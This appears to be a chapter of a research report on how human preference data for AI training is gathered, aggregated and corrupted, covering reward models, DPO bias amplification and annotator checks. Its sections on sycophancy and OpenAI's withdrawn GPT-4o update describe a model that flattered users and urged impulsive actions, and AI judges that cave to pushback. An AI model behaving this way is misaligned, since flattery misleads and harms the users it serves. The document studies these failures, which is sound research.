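An earlier project shows that checking the final text with the public need not be slow or expensive. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. OpenAI supported the work through its programme on democratic inputs. The lead researcher works for Remesh, whose platform the project used.

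For each topic, 250 to 300 Americans read background material, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Software found answers with support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned them into draft clauses. Experts revised the draft, and a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on it. Finally, the team showed the revised guidelines to a sample of 1,000 Americans, together with arguments for and against them.

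Support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars. It was at least 70% in every age, gender, religious, racial, educational and party group the researchers examined. The published accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises report no such vote on the finished rules. Each topic took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

Polling a fresh sample can catch errors introduced after the first group gave its views, including mistakes by GPT-4 or the experts. It also lets people who had no part in the drafting reject the result. But the 1,000 people could only say whether they supported the guidelines, with no alternative version for comparison. A draft with different priorities might also have received 75% support. The figures for individual medical clauses give a developer more guidance than the overall figure, with support ranging from 63% for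 sharing research without giving a diagnosis to 81% for a reminder that the AI is not a doctor.

Support for the guidelines rose after people reviewed them clause by clause. Konya and colleagues present this as basic evidence of deliberation. People may have understood the guidelines better, or they may have felt it would be inconsistent to reject a document after approving most of its parts. The researchers also acknowledge that facilitators made important choices throughout, such as which clauses to include and which experts to consult. They found the experts through their own contacts.

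### Whether discussion improves people's judgments

The strongest evidence for deliberation comes from longer events on ordinary political issues. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss subjects including immigration and health care. They gave participants and a control group the same questionnaires. On the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together, and their feelings about the other party improved. A year later, participants voted differently from the control group. Fishkin's team attributed this to greater political engagement, so it does not show that participants' views on each policy had remained stable.

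Other experiments have found that discussion can make people more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups in two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most of the liberal groups became more liberal and most of the conservative groups became more conservative, an effect Sunstein calls group polarization. Within each group, members' views also became more alike. People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the view they already lean towards, and may also want to impress the others.

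The two results are compatible because the groups were run differently. The Colorado researchers put similar people together and asked them to reach a joint decision. Deliberative polls mix people at random, provide balanced material and moderators, and collect final opinions privately. When Fishkin and colleagues later examined 21 deliberative polls, they found that discussion did not regularly push groups to extremes, make their members' views more alike, or move everyone towards the views of socially advantaged participants. They were assessing their own method, but they had data on over 2,600 combinations of group and issue.

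In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion rewards people who speak in the calm, general style that educated listeners already respect. She cited research on American juries, in which men spoke more than women and people of higher status had more influence. Even when a panel includes the right proportion of each group, a few members can do most of the talking. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to frame it as an argument for the common good.

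An average across many polls can't rule out the problem she describes in a particular group. The problem may also be hard to detect, because people who lose confidence in their view after a fluent speaker dismisses it will sincerely report their changed view. Statement voting removes some of this pressure, since nobody can interrupt an anonymous participant. But only 16% of the participants in Gelauff's conversations submitted any statement, so a small minority still decided what everyone else would vote on.

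Discussion also makes estimates less precise, because people in the same group hear the same arguments and their final answers are no longer independent. If 1,000 people talk in groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the sample gives about as precise an estimate as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 526, people who answered separately. Better-informed answers may justify this loss of precision, but a margin of error that treats the 1,000 answers as independent would be too small.

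Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab run community forums that apply deliberative polling to AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that resemble humans and ones that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it. A later forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey covered AI agents. Participants again supported letting the AI remember earlier conversations if users were informed and had control.

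Participants in a forum about how a chatbot should use personal data can attach conditions to that use, and these conditions are more useful to a developer than a simple yes or no. However, as Revel and Pénigaud observe, deliberative polls still ask people to judge options that someone else has defined. If the organizers leave out the option of not collecting the data at all, it will be missing from the results, however good the discussion is.

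### How much power the sponsor keeps

In all these exercises, the sponsor or its partners chose the subject, and the company that trains the model decided what to do with the results. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the whole public constitution but did not adopt the document for its released models. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

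A company is not necessarily wrong to keep the final decision. A thousand people in an online study have no mandate to decide for a chatbot's other users, and the company remains responsible if a popular rule causes harm. Revel and Pénigaud argue on similar grounds that the output of such tools should guide collective decisions but not bind anyone. They also warn that officials could use that output to justify a decision they had already made.

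Companies can make that kind of misuse harder by telling participants beforehand which decisions are open. Voters in Anthropic's exercise read that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". OpenAI was more specific. It wrote in its published report that a proposal is less likely to succeed if it affects the highest level of the Model Spec, where the company sets rules that users and other businesses can't override. Participants who want to change one of those rules may reasonably decide that writing to a legislator is a better use of their time.

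## How errors in the answers reach the trained model

Every elicitation produces some wrong answers. Training cancels out some of these errors and greatly amplifies others, depending mainly on whether the errors are in the same direction.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 70% of annotators truly prefer response A to response B, but a software fault reverses 20% of the labels at random. A keeps 80% of its supporters' labels (56% of the total) and gains 20% of the labels from B's supporters (6% of the total), so it ends up with 62%. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward difference of 0.49 instead of 0.85, and the developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead. Collecting more labels will still confirm A's lead, and a developer who knows the fault rate can recover the original 70%.

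Now suppose the software works, but the wording of the question makes B sound better. The formula treats the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of the odds, as the reward difference. If the wording shifts the log-odds by −1, the difference falls from 0.85 to −0.15, which reverses the order, and only 46% of the labels favour A. With 100 labels the developer might call this a tie, but with 100,000 they would be confident that people prefer B.

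The same shift would not reverse a clearer preference. If 90% of annotators preferred A, 77% of the labels would still favour it. Shared errors therefore reverse the preference mainly when annotators are closely divided, as they probably are on many contested questions of value.

### What random swapping did to reward models

Besides showing people the wrong choice, Wu reversed labels in training data to see how this affected reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic, reversed between 0% and 50% of them at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 further comparisons with unchanged labels.

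The main measure was the margin, the average difference in score between the response annotators chose and the one they rejected. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, while halving the larger model's margin required reversing 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen response scored higher, changed much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and 4.5 points at 30%. Wu concludes that the standard accuracy check would not reveal the damage.

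A halved margin is less serious than it sounds, because the ranking can stay the same. The formula predicts smaller reward differences whenever labels become noisier. If 90% of people prefer A, the difference is 2.2. Reversing 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 74% and the difference to about 1.05, less than half the original, but A still ranks higher. A reward model that halved all its scores would also rank every response as before.

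Changes in the ranking are better evidence of harm than the drop in accuracy. At 30% corruption, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on 20% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, about 12% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. A developer looking only at accuracy would see just the net drop of 4.5 points.

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong, by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear cases left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it in both models. This is worrying because the kidney studies found that people are least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an annotator who wavers on a close call might pick the less favoured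 response four times out of ten, which does much less damage.

To test the effect on a chatbot's answers, Wu used a language model to write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from samples of up to 64, and the uncorrupted reward model scored the selected responses. Selecting with the uncorrupted model raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained with 50% corruption did no better than choosing at random.

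That last result was bound to happen, because labels decided by coin tosses contain no information about quality. But the corrupted model's scores for the responses it picked rose steadily as the number of available responses increased, so a developer watching those scores would have thought that selection was working. The scores also tended to be higher for longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

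The experiment suggests that reward models can tolerate a good deal of labeling error caused by carelessness alone. The amount is uncertain because Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and commercial reward models are usually larger and may tolerate more. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the total error rate was higher than the swap rate.

Random swapping is much weaker evidence about the errors real annotators make. Wu's swaps were unrelated to the content of the responses, but an annotator who habitually picks the longer or more flattering reply makes patterned errors, which a reward model can learn. Wu's test labels were also free of the added errors. Developers usually test a reward model on labels from the same annotators who supplied the training data, so a model that learned their shared habits would look more accurate.

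### How training enlarges a shared bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted a shared bias to measure how training affects it. They took an existing set of AI responses and signed each with a first name that signalled a man or a woman, and a White or a Black person. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on pairs of responses, with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards women's names and the same towards names associated with Black people. One group of 20 favoured names associated with White people, so when two responses differed only in the name, the one with a name associated with Black people won just 67% of the votes.

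Before direct preference optimization (DPO), the models signed with a woman's name about half the time and with a name associated with Black people about half the time. After DPO, those rates were about 96% and 99%, respectively. The result was similar in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

The DPO formula explains how 67% of the votes can become 99% of the output. A 67% vote share corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.7, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(0.7/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.2, the odds rise 33-fold, and a model that initially chose between two answers equally often would choose the preferred one 97% of the time. Developers want this effect when 67% of annotators recognize the correct answer, but training amplifies a preference for a name in the same way.

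The developer can't tell from the labels alone which case applies. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can be used to work out how biased each annotator is relative to the others, provided enough of them judge the same pairs, but not how much bias they all share. If every annotator overrates long replies by the same amount, the data look the same as they would if the annotators were unbiased and long replies really were better. The developer has to use other evidence to settle this, or decide how often the model should show the trait.

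The team also used MultiPref, a public dataset with 30,847 judgments from 227 real annotators. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. DPO increased the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the smaller model and from 310 to 378 in the larger. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since annotators sometimes prefer a longer reply for being more complete.

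Responses with formatting such as headings and bullet points won about as often as longer ones did. Yet DPO barely changed how often either model used formatting, and the changes were within the margin of error. Developers therefore can't use the size of a bias in the labels to predict how much it will change a model's behaviour.

When the two responses differed in length, the trained models also predicted annotators' later choices more accurately, by 13 percentage points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. This would count in their favour on an ordinary accuracy test.

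Other recent work suggests that such biases are common in reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier efforts to remove them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and biases related to the order of answers. These results don't show how much of the bias came from human annotators, because a reward model can also acquire it from its original training text or from AI-written labels.

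Removing one bias can cause other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats temporary shifts in annotators' state while they work as another possible source of systematic error, which training could amplify in the same way.

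### Training on different people's ratings

Ali and colleagues surveyed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used their ratings to train models on the views of different groups. They also processed the same ratings in several ways. Each participant rated five AI responses on the five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 responses. The team then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

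The reported gaps between groups of participants are differences in odds, which makes them sound larger than they are. Men's ratings were "18% less toxic", meaning that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If 50% of women's ratings reached a given level, about 45% of men's would. The 44% gap in emotional awareness between Black and White participants corresponds to about 59% against 50%.

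The effects on the models were similar in size. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Gender did not significantly affect emotional awareness, and neither politics nor race significantly affected toxicity.

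How the team prepared the ratings often mattered more. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings removed | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average for each response | −0.229 |
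| Five-point scale, most common rating | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Using the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than using the two-point scale, an absolute difference of 0.044. Keeping every rating reduced it by 53% more than using only the most common one, a difference of 0.084. The choice of training algorithm had a larger effect. When the team trained models on both qualities together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for a reinforcement learning method called GRPO.

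All the participants used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their answers afterwards. The comparison of scales therefore shows the harm from discarding detail. The experiment didn't test whether people who see only two options think about the question differently.

The methods of handling disagreement also left different amounts of data. Keeping every toxicity rating gave 5,475, while using one per response gave 1,761. Since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, only about 260 had unanimous ratings. This shortage may largely explain the poor result for unanimous ratings. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences between methods, because averaging also left one rating per response and did nearly as well as keeping them all.

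Ties are a simpler explanation for the weak result from using the most common rating. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, no rating is the most common, and the researchers broke such ties at random. With about three raters and a five-point scale, this must have happened often. In a tie, the method amounts to using one person's rating, which reduced toxicity by nearly the same amount.

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but a less toxic model is not necessarily more faithful to its raters. If 70% of raters find a blunt reply acceptable and 30% find it toxic, a model that never gives such replies will get a better toxicity score even though most raters accept them. All seven models were also "uncensored" versions with weak safeguards, so their toxicity could fall further than an ordinary commercial chatbot's.

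The same problem affects the comparison between groups. GPT-4o-mini might score emotional awareness as a liberal would, in which case a model that had perfectly learned conservatives' idea of it would score lower, and the researchers would record this as worse performance. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 responses, but that doesn't show whether the participants would have agreed. Asking new members of each group to rate the trained models' answers would have been a better test of faithfulness.

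### What a single score does when people disagree

A reward model that gives each response a single score has to combine conflicting opinions, even if the developer never chose a rule for doing so. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score.

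The result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 55 annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons against each of the other two, for an average of 55%. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 72.5%. The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative.

That may be a good outcome, since 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But B wins only because the developer also generated C, which is nobody's favourite. Without C, A would have won. Too little variety among the candidate responses can therefore change which response the model learns to give, even when everyone answers honestly.

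Annotators can also gain by answering dishonestly. If A's 55 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45% and A wins. Crowdworkers paid a few dollars have little reason to do this, but activists in a public exercise might.

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that asks its users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit from the information because it wastes their time. The other 20% gain 10 points each. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% vote against the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

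If low-income students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right by this standard. The votes would be the same in both cases, which is the intuition behind another of the team's proofs, that no algorithm can always work out average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people to rate how strong their preferences are could help, though the team warns that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

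Standard preference learning ranks responses by average benefit when differences between annotators behave like random noise that is the same for every response. That may be roughly true when annotators judge which of two summaries is clearer, but not in the grant example, where one group has much more at stake.

The theory covers anything that influences an answer but is not included in the reward model's input, such as the question the annotator was asked. In Anthropic's published comparisons, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of comparisons and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model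 trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

The researchers' alternative is a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because the two kinds of annotator disagree about it. When the researchers ranked responses by the bottom of the range, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time. It predicted which ordinary responses people found helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model.

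### How a taste for agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when training makes it worse. When a user is mistaken, a model usually agrees in some of its answers and corrects the mistake in others. Light training increases agreement if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. Heavier training can increase agreement even if only a few agreeing answers have very high rewards. But if the model almost never agreed with the mistake before training, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

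The team tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then used a reward model to choose the best of several answers. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the rest. Overall, though, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than a version trained without it.

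This experiment used reward models that were already trained, so it can't show how much of their bias toward agreement came from annotators. Shapira and colleagues base that link on their mathematics and on an earlier analysis of preference data, which found that people favoured responses matching the user's beliefs even when the analysis controlled for truthfulness. Annotators may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

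If annotators' own mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. It would apply to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a public chatbot, where the user who holds the mistaken belief also judges the correction.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

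OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said these ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but could favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

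A thumbs-up may accurately measure whether someone liked an answer, but the error is to treat it as a measure of whether the answer was good for them. Someone who is furious and asks whether to quit their job may sincerely approve of a reply that encourages them to, and regret it a month later.

The final checks had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. The results were favourable, as one would expect if the update had learned to please people. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the new version, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' impressions were few and subjective, but they didn't depend on whether the model had pleased the person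 it was talking to.

How much the thumbs data contributed remains uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. It said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have separated the causes by retraining the update without the thumbs signal, then without each of the other changes, and comparing how often each version endorsed a user's mistake. It reported no such test in either statement.

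## Checking and correcting an elicitation

When OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update, some expert testers had doubts, but users reacted favourably. Those reactions could not show that users' approval was the wrong measure. A useful check needs other evidence, such as a second answer from the same person or that person's account of what the question meant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend the first five checks in this table.

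| Check | Procedure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Ask the same person the same question again later | Random answers and weak preferences | Errors the person makes every time |
| Reworded items | Ask the same question in different words | Answers that depend on wording | Biases common to all the wordings |
| Randomized order | Vary the order of questions and the position of responses | Fatigue, or a habit of picking the response on the left | Errors unrelated to order |
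| Differential item functioning | Match people from different groups on their other answers, then compare one item | Items that work differently across groups | Different readings within a group |
| Cognitive interviews | Ask people how they understood the question | Unexpected readings | How common each reading is |
| Returning conclusions | Show participants the resulting rule or summary | Researchers' misinterpretations | Objections from people who agree too readily or never took part |

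### Repeating, rewording and reordering questions

Repeating some items adds little to the cost of an elicitation. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating, for a total of $5,000. Having each person rate 100 of those items twice adds 500 ratings, or $250. A repeat should come after at least 20 other items, and preferably in another session, so that people don't just remember their first answer.

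If 20% of the 500 repeated pairs are inconsistent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points. That is enough to distinguish a 20% rate from a 30% rate. Ghafouri's team suggests at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but the margin for an individual with 20 repeats is about 18 points. If a developer used 20 repeats and excluded everyone with more than 30% inconsistent answers, they would wrongly remove about 9% of the people whose true rate was 20%.

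The 3.5-point margin also applies only to those five annotators. Suppose true rates across the whole pool have a standard deviation of 10 points. Five annotators with 100 repeats each would estimate the pool's average to within about 9 points, and 50 annotators with ten repeats each would estimate it to within about 4. The developer has to choose which estimate matters more, because spreading the same 500 judgments over more annotators makes the estimate for each individual less precise.

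*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want chatbots to use what they remember about users. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When they had first called a response only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), too small a sample to rule out a true rate of 50%. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better", which made the labels more dependable but left close decisions untested.

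When a question is reworded, someone has to decide which versions are equivalent. Ghafouri's team treats "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They also treat asking how "harmful" a prompt is as equivalent to asking how "dangerous" it is, although a request for a cruel joke may be harmful without being dangerous.

Giving each version to a different half of the annotators takes little extra work, but it can miss changes that cancel out across annotators, as individual differences did for the two PluriHarms prompts about app security. Finding such changes requires having the same people answer both versions.

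Randomizing the position of responses reveals whether annotators tend to click on one side and stops that bias from favouring one response. Suppose 20% of annotators always click on the left and 70% of the others prefer response A. Annotators will choose A 76% of the time when it is on the left and 56% when it is on the right, and this 20-point gap reveals the bias. If A appears on each side half the time, they choose it 66% of the time overall. This is below 70% because the careless clicks remain in the data, split evenly between the two responses.

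### Finding people who read the question differently

In the earlier example, annotators choose between a list of steps and a sympathetic reply to a user who has lost a job. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "practical" picks the list on Monday and again on Friday. She also picks it when the question asks which reply assists the user more effectively, and when the replies swap sides. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "kind" picks the sympathetic reply all four times.

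Both have perfect consistency scores. Giving more weight to consistent annotators would therefore increase the influence of both readings without revealing that they differ.

Differential item functioning analysis can sometimes find the problem. Suppose annotators in two countries each judge whether 20 replies, one of them sympathetic, are helpful. The developer compares people from both countries who called 12 of the other 19 replies helpful, and who therefore seem equally willing to use the word. If 80% of these people in one country and 45% in the other call the sympathetic reply helpful, that item works differently in the two countries. People may understand the word differently, or they may agree on its meaning and disagree about whether sympathy helps.

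The analysis needs several items for each construct and information about the annotators. If annotators in one country apply a stricter standard to every reply, matching people on their other answers hides the difference. The method also fails if the people who read "helpful" as "kind" are spread evenly across the groups the developer compares.

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks an annotator to put the question into their own words or to think aloud while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators. If 10% of the pool reads the question in the same unexpected way, 15 interviews have a 79% chance of including at least one such annotator. The developer can then ask the whole pool which reading they used. People may still misreport why they chose a reply, as Nisbett and Wilson warned, but asking during the task reduces the risk.

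Once it is clear how participants interpret "helpfulness," the developer can replace the question about it with separate questions about practical use and kindness. The developer still has to decide how much each should count.

A developer can test its interpretation of participants' answers by showing them its conclusions. Since some people agree with almost any reasonable statement, approval alone is weak evidence. The developer could show half the participants the rule it inferred from their answers and the other half a version with an important change. If 80% approve of the first and 75% of the second, the 80% doesn't show that the developer understood them. Showing AI replies that follow each version would make the difference easier to see.

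### Reweighting the annotator pool

Developers can correct some imbalances in who answered without collecting new answers. Suppose 80% of group X and 30% of group Y prefer response A. If 70% of respondents belong to X, A gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of choices. If only 30% of the population belongs to X, the true figure is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%, and most people prefer B.

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Each answer from X counts 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 times and each answer from Y counts 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times, which gives the correct 45%. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 answers weighted this way give about as precise an estimate as 568 answers from a pool that already matched the population.

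*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training data through Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies answers from underrepresented groups. In the example above, multiplying both weights by 7/3 gives 1 for X and 5.4 for Y. The developer would round 5.4 to 5 and include each answer from Y five times, which leaves A at 46%.

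The team tested PAIR on the 3,000 tweets from Kern's experiment. They simulated a population in which half the people were less likely to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely, shifting each type's probability by 5 to 30 percentage points. A balanced pool had six annotators of each type for every tweet. An unbalanced pool had six of the less sensitive type and three of the more sensitive type, and PAIR corrected it by using those three people's labels twice. The team then trained classifiers on each pool's labels.

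For offensive language, the classifier trained on the unbalanced pool gave less accurate probabilities as the difference between the two types grew. With PAIR, its probabilities were about as accurate as those of the classifier trained on the balanced pool. But the classifiers' F1 scores, which measure yes-or-no accuracy, hardly differed between the pools. A classifier that puts the chance that people find a tweet offensive at 73% when the true figure is 80% still gives the right yes-or-no answer. A developer who wants a model to learn how divided people are also needs accurate probabilities.

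PAIR did not help overall with hate speech, which was much rarer, but it seemed to help with both kinds of label on tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had labelled. The simulation also favoured the method, because the two types fully explained the bias and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues point out that real developers need accurate population figures and honest information from annotators, and must know which traits affect the answers.

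Weighting fails when a group's members in the pool have different preferences from the group as a whole. Suppose a population is 30% X members and 70% Y members, and A is preferred by 80% of X members and 30% of Y members, so its true support is 45%. If 50% of the Y members in the pool prefer A, the weighted result is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%, which wrongly gives A a majority. If nobody from a group took part, the group has no answers to weight. Weighting also can't correct a misleading question, because it changes only how much each answer counts.

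### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose in ways that fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short routes, and an algorithm estimated the point values from their choices.

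The algorithm needs an assumption about what people compare. Suppose one route collects two coins but ends six moves further from the goal than the other. Someone who compares the points earned so far will choose the route with the coins, while someone who compares the quality of the decisions will choose the other, because the detour gains 2 points but later loses 6. Hatgis-Kessell's team calls the first assumption the partial return model of preference and the second the regret model.

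The researchers first displayed the relevant score beside each route, with about 40 people in each condition. People's choices moved towards whichever model the score represented. A developer can't display these scores in practice, because they would already need to know the values the algorithm is meant to learn.

In the next experiment, which had ten people in each condition, some people learned to calculate one of the scores themselves. Their choices again fitted the intended model better than those of an untrained group, but the algorithm learned worse point values from people trained on partial return than from the untrained group.

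When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, the partial return training carried over to their choices, but the regret training did not. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

Changing only the question from the standard "Which path do you prefer?" had smaller effects. With nine people in each condition, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards partial return, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to favour a third model significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

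Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, where the researchers had taught everyone the point values and could check whether the algorithm recovered them. If training people helps the algorithm recover those point values, the measurement has improved.

Nobody can check a chatbot's answer about euthanasia against a known scoring table. Suppose a developer trains annotators to prefer whichever reply gives more information, and their agreement rises from 65% to 90%. The training has improved their work if they are supposed to apply the company's own standard, but if they are supposed to represent the public, the developer has put its own view into their answers.

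Discussion between annotators raises the same question. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models that score AI-written research reports, had three PhD annotators independently rank the reports for each task and then discuss their disagreements. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. Annotators may have pointed out errors that others had missed, or some may have given way. New annotators working alone could help show which happened. If discussion corrected mistakes, their rankings should match the agreed rankings better than they match the original ones.

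Developers can also change the algorithm to fit people. In the second game, untrained participants' choices fitted the regret model better than trained participants' choices fitted the partial return model. Participants would have needed less training if the algorithm had assumed regret, although regret is harder to compute.

### AI judges

Many developers now use language models to compare responses because the models are fast and cheap. Wu tested fifteen models as judges with a version of the swapped-choice experiment. Each model compared two responses and gave its reasons. In a calm follow-up message, Wu then told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

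Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human annotators because the conversation still contained the models' original choice. When Wu removed the reasons and kept only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted the false statement, with or without the reasons.

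The models did much worse when the follow-up message correctly stated their choice but said that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models that received the correct version of this test, the median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time.

AI judges ordinarily answer once, and nobody argues with them, so the 91.4% is not an error rate for AI-labelled data. All fifteen models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. The result is still a reason to keep the developer's hopes out of the instructions, for example by not telling the judge which response came from the new model.

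The stronger objection concerns the task design. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label Kern's tweets under 12 designs. On average, GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8% of the tweets hateful, while GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% hateful. The standard margin of error for 3,000 tweets is 1.7 points, but including the variation between models and designs raised it to 17.7 points. Showing six tweets at a time increased hate speech labels in three models and reduced them in four, so a developer can't apply the same correction to every model.

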